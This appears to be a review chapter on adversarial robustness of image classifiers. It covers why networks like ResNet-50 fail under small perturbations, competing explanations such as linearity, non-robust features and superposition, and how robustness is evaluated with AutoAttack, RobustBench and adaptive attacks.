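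The robustness of a ResNet-50 also depends on the task it is trained for. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits in equal parts. They trained some ResNet-50 networks to name the object in each blend and others to name the digit. The two groups differed in their robustness to FGSM, although they had the same architecture and saw the same kind of image. The test is limited because it used only FGSM, with budgets as large as 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels.

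### Architecture or training?

Transfer tests are a poor way to compare the robustness of architectures because the results depend heavily on how similar the target is to the surrogate, the model used to make the perturbations. In Wang, Mo and colleagues' experiments, PGD perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 on 54.5% of images but ConViT-B, a vision transformer, on only 2.8%. Perturbations made on ViT-B reversed the order, fooling ResNet-152 on 8.0% of images and ConViT-B on 17.1%.

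White-box tests at a large budget don't help much either, because undefended networks of all kinds fail almost completely. In the 2026 benchmark, the momentum attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images when it used that network's own gradients, and several attacks designed for transformers fooled the ViT they were computed on at least 99.8% of the time.

Greater depth can also make a network look more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues found that single-step attacks succeeded less often as depth increased from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. They suggest that the loss changes more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a single gradient less reliable. Ten steps of PGD at 16/255 still caused ResNet-152 to misclassify 99.9% of images.

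Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) provide the best evidence on how training affects robustness. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, they compared 48 sets of ResNet-50 weights that differ only in how they were trained. They used PGD attacks with a budget of only 0.5/255 because networks without adversarial training have almost no accuracy left at larger budgets.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
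|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Ordinary training by another group | 75.8% | 18.9% |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| DINO, pretraining without labels | 75.3% | 13.3% |
| Newer recipe A3 | 77.6% | 23.3% |
| Newer recipe A1 | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Newer recipe A1H | 80.1% | 36.1% |
| NoisyMix, a data augmentation method | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 72.0% | 66.4% |

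The two ordinarily trained networks differ by only half a percentage point, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance. The A recipes are Wightman and colleagues' improved procedures. Higher clean accuracy can't fully explain their advantage, since A1 and A1H have the same clean accuracy but differ by more than eight points under attack.

The attack's step size is 2/255, four times the budget, so after projection every step moves each pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. This amounts to repeated full-size FGSM steps, and smaller steps might find more errors. The A recipes also train with a different loss function, which could make the attacker's cross-entropy gradient less useful. Part of their advantage may therefore be due to gradient masking, and these results give no evidence that they would withstand a budget of 4/255.

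Even so, changing only the training moves one architecture from 12% to 66% on the same test. A comparison between ResNet-50 and a newer design is therefore hard to interpret if the newer network also had a newer training recipe. ConvNeXt-L's much lower failure rate under the circle masks is also hard to interpret, because the network is larger than ResNet-50 as well as newer.

Small parts of an architecture can also confound the comparison. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded networks with a different activation function because changing it can affect performance drastically, citing work on adversarial training with smooth activations. Another such part is the stem, which in vision transformers and ConvNeXt normally cuts the image into patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) also trains versions whose stems use ordinary convolutions, each followed by layer normalisation and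 a smooth activation. This adds very few parameters, so the stem's effect can be measured at nearly constant model size. The study also includes a ConvNeXt variant arranged like a transformer but with convolutions in place of attention, which helps separate the effect of attention from that of the overall layout.

The fairest test of the shortcuts themselves would compare the plain and residual 34-layer networks that He and colleagues built, because they have the same layers and training data. The test should use minimum-norm attacks as well as PGD at a range of small perturbation budgets, in case a weak gradient made the plain network look robust. It should count only images that both networks label correctly before the attack, since the plain one makes more errors on unperturbed images.

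## Why classifiers are brittle: the main explanations

Architecture and training affect how easily a network fails, but undefended networks of every common design lose almost all their accuracy under small gradient-based perturbations. Researchers have therefore looked for a shared cause. They have proposed near-linear behaviour over a very large number of inputs, reliance on predictive patterns that people overlook, interference between features inside the network, limits set by geometry and by the amount of training data, and a preference for texture over shape. Several of these explanations may be true at once. Most of them concern tiny perturbations aimed at a particular network, so they may not explain failures under overlays.

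### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity in the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x, an FGSM step changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. The same argument applies to a deep network only if the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum near a typical image. Goodfellow and colleagues found this plausible because designers choose nearly linear components, such as the ReLU, to make training easy.

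For an image of ResNet-50's size, suppose the 150,528 weights follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The average absolute weight is then 0.01 × √(2/π), or 0.00798. With a budget of 4/255, the two kinds of change are

sign-aligned: 4/255 × 150,528 × 0.00798 ≈ 18.8

random signs, typical size: 4/255 × √150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 0.061

This ratio, about 310, is the same as the one for FGSM and random noise on ResNet-50. For n inputs the ratio is √(2n/π), so for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it is only about 22.

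Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM at ε = 0.25 to attack two classifiers of MNIST digits. A linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed images, and a deeper network mislabelled 89.4%. That perturbation is large, about 64 brightness levels, but the comparison shows that a classifier can fail without being deep or highly nonlinear.

The argument compares two perturbations with each other, but what matters is how large the perturbation is relative to the gap between classes. If we replace every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels and divide each weight by four, the number of inputs quadruples, but every image keeps its score, ‖w‖₁ is unchanged, and the attacker needs the same change per pixel as before. Extra inputs help the attacker only if the gap between classes grows more slowly than the total change the attacker can make to the score. If the gap grows only as √n, as a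 sum of unrelated contributions would, the mean squared change needed per pixel falls as 1/n.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested real networks by shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and training separate networks at each size. They trained 192 networks in all, including ResNet-50. For each one, they found the mean squared change at which an attack succeeds on 90% of the images the network labelled correctly before the attack. The table converts their ResNet-50 results to root-mean-square brightness levels. One dataset contains 30 kinds of food, and the other contains AI-generated pictures, where the task is to identify the generator.

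| Images and training | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, undefended | 0.94 | 0.33 | 7.8 times |
| Food, adversarially trained | 4.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 times |
| AI pictures, undefended | 0.67 | 0.06 | 132 times |
| AI pictures, adversarially trained | 1.8 | 0.12 | 235 times |

The number of inputs rises 39-fold between the two sizes. The required change would stay the same if the added pixels were pure duplicates, and would fall 39-fold if the inputs' contributions were unrelated. The food results lie between these two cases, but for the AI-generated pictures the required change falls several times more than the increase in inputs could explain under either assumption. A likely reason is that generators leave faint, fine traces that shrinking removes, so only the large-image networks can rely on them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest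 that the effect is stronger where classification depends on weak cues.

Another of their networks supports the same conclusion. It uses a CLIP model that resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so it always receives the same number of values, but on food the required mean squared change still fell by a factor of 6.5. Linearity explains why attackers can use gradients so efficiently, but not why a network gives so much weight to details that a fraction of a brightness level can alter.

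### Predictive patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that classifiers are brittle because they rely on faint patterns that help predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards only accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change. Networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns, so a perturbation made on one will often fool another.

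The definitions are easiest to state for two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature f is a function that turns an image into a number.

- A useful feature has an average of y · f(x) above zero, so it tends to agree with the label.
- A robust feature keeps that average above zero even after an attacker has changed each image within the budget to make y · f as small as possible.
- A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

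If a feature f has an average y · f(x) of 0.3 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the feature helps classify ordinary photographs but indicates the wrong class under attack.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, to a person, the labels look wrong.

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a new label at random, say cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
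3. Store the result, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs only.
5. Test it on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

The new network reached about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. It should have done no better than guessing if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of one network.

The journal *Distill* published a set of replies that year. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbation may also shift robust features slightly towards the new label, in which case the new network could be learning from those. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. Training on them taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs, so some adversarial examples seem to be just bugs. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from unperturbed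 images that carry another network's wrong labels, which suggests that the original experiment may be one case of a broader effect. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that bugs can exist but defended the narrower claim that non-robust features are real and account for many adversarial examples, especially those that transfer.

Assigning new labels by a fixed rule instead of at random is a good control for the leakage problem. Every dog becomes a "cat", every cat a "frog" and so on. Robust features then consistently indicate the wrong class on the test set, so any accuracy above chance must come from something else. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested both random and fixed relabeling, using ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a smaller ResNet for ImageNet-9, which has nine animal classes at 64 × 64 pixels.

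| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on unperturbed images | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Random, with matching perturbations | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Fixed rule, with matching perturbations | 21.9% | 38.3% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11.1% |

The control cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half, which partly supports Goh's objection for that dataset, but both networks still perform well above chance. The fixed rule may also overcorrect, since the robust features now reduce accuracy. The true contribution of non-robust features probably lies between the results in the last two experimental rows.

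Springer and colleagues tested whether these faint patterns are accidents of the dataset, unrelated to the object, or small parts of the things people see, such as a cat's whiskers. They made test images in which only robust features should be informative. For each test photograph, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and adjusted it until it produced the same response as the photograph in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained only on non-robust patterns should fail on these images, unless those patterns occur together with the robust ones.

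The network trained on random labels scored between 21% and 23% on these CIFAR-10 images when they came from adversarially trained networks. With the fixed rule, the score fell to between 11% and 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of these test sets also came from networks with so little robustness that the images may still have contained non-robust patterns. On the animal photographs of ImageNet-9, the fixed-rule network scored between 22% and 24%, against 11.1% for guessing. The two kinds of feature therefore seem to overlap, more clearly on ImageNet-9 than on CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues also report that perturbations made using adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks than those made using ordinary ones, as one would expect if the perturbations alter patterns that many networks share.

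### Perturbations that also sway people

If transferable perturbations alter real features that make a dog look like a dog, they might affect people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They optimised each perturbation to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, and gave each network a first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does. Participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The short exposure makes people err even on clean pictures, so a small effect can be measured. It also leaves the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, a kind of feedback that networks like ResNet-50 don't have.

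The perturbations were visible, changing pixel values by up to 32 levels, eight times the usual budget, so people might have made more errors simply because the pictures were worse. To check, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped version has nearly the same statistics but no longer lines up with the object, and it changed the predictions of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5% of images. The upright version fooled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

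| Pair of classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two thirds of the results in the last column are in the expected direction, so the effect is real but far from universal. The effect averaged over all trials was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline significant for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

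A further test almost entirely rules out picture quality as the explanation. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", when shown an object from neither, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of up to 40 levels aimed at one of the two. If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, they should have picked the targeted class half the time, but they picked it significantly more often for all three pairs of classes.

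This supports the feature explanation over the idea that perturbations are arbitrary faults in a network. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often broke up or strengthened the object's edges and altered its texture. But they chose large perturbations that fool many networks, and a change of 4/255 computed on a single ResNet-50 may contain much less that people can respond to. The perturbations also generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

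Perturbations made using robust networks can affect people even without such a brief glimpse. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to perturb images, then showed them to people for up to 0.8 seconds. Perturbations with an L2 norm of 30 changed what people reported seeing, whereas random ones of that size had no effect. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a well-chosen perturbation less than a quarter of that size can change what a person sees.

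### Features that share directions

Many researchers picture a hidden layer as storing each feature as a direction: the layer's output h is a sum of feature vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present, aᵢ. A layer with d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles. Superposition is the arrangement in which a network stores more features than that by letting the directions overlap. With vectors of length 1, reading feature j then gives

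vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

This sum, called interference, usually stays small because few features are active in any one photograph. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that they all push the reading in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar argument about pixels rather than overlapping features.

A hypothetical layer with two numbers and four classes shows how this fails. The class vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the reading for class 1 is a₁ − a₃ and the reading for class 2 is a₂ − a₄. The network picks the class with the highest reading.

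| | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Reading for class 1 | Reading for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After changes of 0.04 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the change, but the network now predicts class 2. With four separate directions, it would have predicted correctly.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks on a task of this kind. They report that PGD's perturbations closely match the direction their theory predicts is optimal, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for their theory than it seems, because in a linear network that direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients whether or not features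 overlap.

Their other tests provide stronger evidence. When they gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the label also altered the correct answer. They also varied how the features occurred together in the training data. With independent features, networks trained from different random starts arranged their feature directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between networks. The transfer rate was 98% when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

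For real images, Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last hidden layer of vision transformers to a few dimensions. They then compared how each attack on the pixels pushed each class with how the overlaps in the final layer predicted it would. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes and only 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without narrowing the layer, by concentrating the network's responses in fewer directions.

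Overlap can shape an attack, but an ordinary network can be vulnerable without much overlap between classes. ResNet-50 reads its 1,000 classes from 2,048 channels, so its last layer has room to keep them all apart, yet it has no robustness at 4/255. If interference causes this vulnerability, it must arise from a low effective dimension or among features in earlier layers. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the image experiments did not recover such intermediate features. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but leave open whether it is necessary.

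Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of this brittleness. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed in more features and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarially trained networks packed in fewer features per number than ordinary networks at the same level of feature activity. In the pair they examined most closely, average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

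Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for ImageNet they used a proxy. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. It rebuilt the layers of adversarially trained ResNets more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but there is a fairly simple one. An adversarially trained network may ignore much of an image's fine detail, and a layer with less varied content is easier to rebuild even if none of its features overlap. (They call the networks ResNet-18 but list channel counts of 256 to 2,048, which belong to ResNet-50, so the architecture is also in some doubt.)

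They also counted active features in the last stage. Clean images activated 126 on average, PGD images 351 and FGSM images 128. The increase under PGD fits their account, but FGSM usually fools undefended networks too, apparently without activating many extra features in that stage.

### Does geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorists argue that no training method could remove adversarial examples, because in a space with many dimensions nearly every point lies close to any sizeable region, a property called concentration of measure. For example, if points are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each of 150,528 dimensions, a typical point is 388 from the centre, but a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of all points is only 2.33 from the centre. A classifier that errs only beyond that boundary is right 99% of the time, yet nearly every point is close to an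 error.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2019) turned this into a theorem for images. It treats an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one per pixel value, and assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. In the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, an image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

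1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and ε = 1 would already give 99.3%. Spread over 150,528 values, an L2 change of 1 is about two thirds of a brightness level.

But an evenly spread class would consist almost entirely of images that look like noise. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube, so U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume photographs occupy by fitting a box around each class. For food pictures of 96 × 96 pixels, the volume was about exp(−2.27n), with n = 27,648. At that density, the theorem gives no guarantee for root-mean-square changes below roughly 217 of 255 brightness levels.

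Their estimates are rough because they generated only about 30,000 altered copies of the pictures in each class. That is about ten per dimension at 32 × 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96 × 96, and the thinner sampling may account for part of the shrinkage they found at larger sizes. Even so, the conclusion that the theorem doesn't apply to photographs seems safe. Human performance is also evidence that brittleness isn't inevitable, since anyone who looks for a few seconds can label nearly all of these perturbed pictures correctly. So a classifier robust to changes of 4/255 exists, though nobody has worked out how to train a network to match it.

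One prediction from the geometric argument did hold up fairly well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to targeted attacks and concluded that the extra change needed to force one particular label should shrink as images grow. On food pictures, targeted attacks needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 × 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. On the AI-generated pictures, however, the ratio showed no steady decline, starting at 3.5 and ending at 3.9.

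### Too few examples or too few parameters

Robustness may be possible but require more training data than ordinary accuracy does. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that each form a normally distributed cloud. With suitable spacing, a single training example is enough to label new points accurately. To label them accurately under L-infinity perturbations of a fixed maximum size, any method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as the square root of the number of input dimensions. This result depends on how the data are distributed. When they replaced the clouds with random black-and-white patterns, a simple thresholding step removed the need for extra examples.

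Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the size of the network. They consider the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change per unit of L2 distance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a network with p parameters that fits N examples with d inputs each has

L ≥ √(Nd/p)

The result has four main assumptions:

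- The inputs come from a distribution with a strong concentration property (isoperimetry), or from a mixture of a few such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise.
- The network fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, so it has partly memorised them.
- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and these stay within reasonable limits.

For ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images with 150,528 inputs each, the formula gives an L of about 87. Reducing L to 1 would require about 190 billion parameters. Both figures are almost certainly too high, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that the effective number of inputs is far below 150,528.

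ImageNet clearly meets the noise condition, because many of its labels are wrong. But ResNet-50 may not fit those labels closely enough, since ordinary training usually leaves it with many errors on its training images. L also describes the network only at its steepest point, which need not be near a photograph. The law suggests why larger networks might be easier to make robust, but it can't be the main reason that an ordinary ResNet-50 fails when pixels change by a fraction of a brightness level. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, adversarial training more than tripled ResNet-50's accuracy under attack without adding parameters.

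### Texture, and pictures missing from training

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) compared how people and networks classify pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 about 22%. Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture useless as a cue, raised its share of shape-based answers to 81%. This training also improved its performance under many kinds of noise and other distortion.

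Reducing a network's reliance on texture evidently doesn't protect it against gradient-based attacks. In the best comparison available, among the ResNet-50 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper attacked, the one trained only on stylised pictures did worse than the one trained with the original recipe. This contradicts the explanation that a preference for texture makes networks brittle because a faint pattern spread over the whole image can imitate a texture but can't easily move an outline.

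ImageNet also contains few photographs with semi-transparent grids drawn over them. A network that has never seen such pictures has had no reason to learn which parts to ignore. This gap in the training data hardly helps to explain gradient-based perturbations, and training a network on blends does not make it resist those perturbations. Kunhardt and colleagues also compared networks trained on digit-and-object blends with networks trained on the unblended pictures. They measured how fast accuracy fell, relative to each network's clean accuracy, as FGSM's budget grew. The ResNet-50 networks trained on blends were generally less robust, whether their task was to name the digit or the object.

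### Which explanations cover blends?

Linearity predicts that blends should have little effect on the score. A black overlay at 25% opacity changes a uniform picture of value 200 by an L2 norm of about 76. With the random weights used earlier, this would typically change the score by 0.76, compared with 18.8 for the sign-aligned change of 4/255. The overlay alters each pixel value more than twelve times as much, but its effect on the score is about 25 times smaller because it is not aligned with the weights.

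The strongest of Zimmerli and colleagues' circle masks fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image, so the masks can't be acting like random directions. Trained filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and a grid of coloured shapes has plenty of both. The overlay doesn't need to be designed for a particular network if it contains features that most networks respond to.

The geometric theorems concern whether a harmful perturbation exists near an image. They give no reason to expect that a grid drawn without knowledge of the network would be harmful, and neither does the bound from Bubeck and Sellke.

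Non-robust features explain blending little better, since they are defined by how far a small, carefully chosen change can shift them. Blending also reduces the contrast of robust and non-robust patterns by the same proportion, so there is no obvious reason for the network to lose one kind first. Interference is a more promising explanation, because an overlay activates features that seldom occur with those of a dog or a teapot, and overlapping directions could turn them into evidence for the wrong class. Neither of the two superposition studies tested overlays, but an easy test would be to count the features that a mask activates, as Gorton and Lewis did for PGD, and compare the result with noise of the same L2 norm.

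If classifiers fail on overlays because ordinary training data lacks them, a little training on overlays should help a lot. Zimmerli and colleagues found that fine-tuning on masks helped a lot, at least for masks in familiar colours. A preference for texture could also explain the failures, because a dense grid covers surfaces with a new texture but leaves much of an object's outline visible. One could test this by running masked images through the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures.

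Missing training data still can't be the whole cause. Swinv2-L withstood the circle masks far better than ResNet-50, although there is no sign that it was trained on such masks. It was trained on more labelled images and had a different architecture and far more parameters, and any of these could have helped it recognise an object from the parts still visible.

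## How robustness is measured, and defences that failed the test

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget. Many published defences owed their good results to weak attacks, and their accuracy fell sharply, often to zero, under attacks designed for them.

Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, because the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Methods that prove a lower bound often give a figure far below the true value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack works.

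### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a property of a defence that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
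- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous on the way back to the pixels.

The three-input classifier used earlier for FGSM shows the first problem. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.05 before classification. Rounding leaves the dog image, (0.60, 0.30, 0.05), unchanged, so its score is still 0.35. The score is now a step function of the pixel values, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. But rounding also leaves the adversarial image that FGSM found earlier, (0.50, 0.40, 0.00), unchanged, so its score is still −0.20 and it still fools the classifier.

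Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, though they warn that the list may not catch every case:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, although a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture, so the success rate should be 100%.
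- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Large logits can also mask the cross-entropy gradient, through the rounding described earlier with the Carlini–Wagner attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) studied one defended CIFAR-10 network where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. They divided all its logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, and PGD became much more effective.

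### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack by hand. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

1. **APGD with cross-entropy loss.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far.
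2. **APGD with a difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.** This attack uses the same search but a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
3. **FAB.** Like DeepFool, it looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. It also tries nine target classes.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

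In its simpler, untargeted form, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z(y) − highest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the earlier image with logits of 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for cat, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If a defence multiplies the logits by 100, the probability of dog rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient disappears, but the DLR loss is still −0.5 and its gradient is unchanged.

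The four attacks fail on different networks. The table gives accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, with budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
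| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

In the second row, an evaluator who used only the cross-entropy loss would have reported nearly 90% robust accuracy for a network that has no robustness. In the last row, FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while the black-box attack lowered accuracy more than every white-box attack, which is the second sign of masking. On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other and the black-box attack is weaker, as expected if the gradients are sound.

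Across 49 deterministic networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used a far more computationally intensive attack with 180 restarts.

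### What RobustBench standardises

RobustBench fixes most of the choices that would otherwise differ between papers. Every network on a given leaderboard is tested with the same limit on perturbation size. For ImageNet the limit is 4/255 in the L-infinity norm, and for CIFAR-10 it is either 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 0.5 in the L2 norm. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves, and if anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, they record the lower accuracy in a separate column.

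RobustBench's ImageNet table includes an undefended baseline, the ordinary ResNet-50, which has a robust accuracy of 0.00%. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but it isn't quite right in stating that RobustBench has no undefended baselines.

A network must meet three conditions to be listed:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
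- It gives the same output every time for the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

RobustBench's rules exclude defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably. Randomness also makes robust accuracy hard to define. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised defence that mislabelled unperturbed images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified. Because of these rules, RobustBench provides little information on many input-cleaning and purification methods, which are often random or have gradients that are hard to compute.

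AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that follow the benchmark's rules. It therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the white-box attacks reached. When Croce and colleagues published the benchmark, only the network by Xiao and colleagues had triggered this warning. Croce's team reran Square Attack on that network with 30 random restarts instead of one, and its accuracy dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

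### Why a defence needs its own attack

Xiao and colleagues' defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately disrupts the gradients. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept and makes the output jump, so an attacker can't use the gradient before the jump to predict the output after it.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD's loss fluctuated wildly on the k-winners-take-all defence and that the attack's successes seemed accidental. They smoothed out the fluctuations by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps, this attack reduced a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also been adversarially trained, which normally gives real robustness, so adding k-winners-take-all had made it much less robust. This is probably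 because the attack used in training was too weak to find the examples the network needed to learn from.

An attack like this one, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is called an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that attempted one rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been evaluated this way, and circumvented every one using known techniques.

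The most common fault was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering what the new defence required. Many evaluations also used a loss that poorly reflected whether an attack succeeded, so even maximising it perfectly might not change the predicted label. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and were often little more than gradient descent against the one component the defence relied on.

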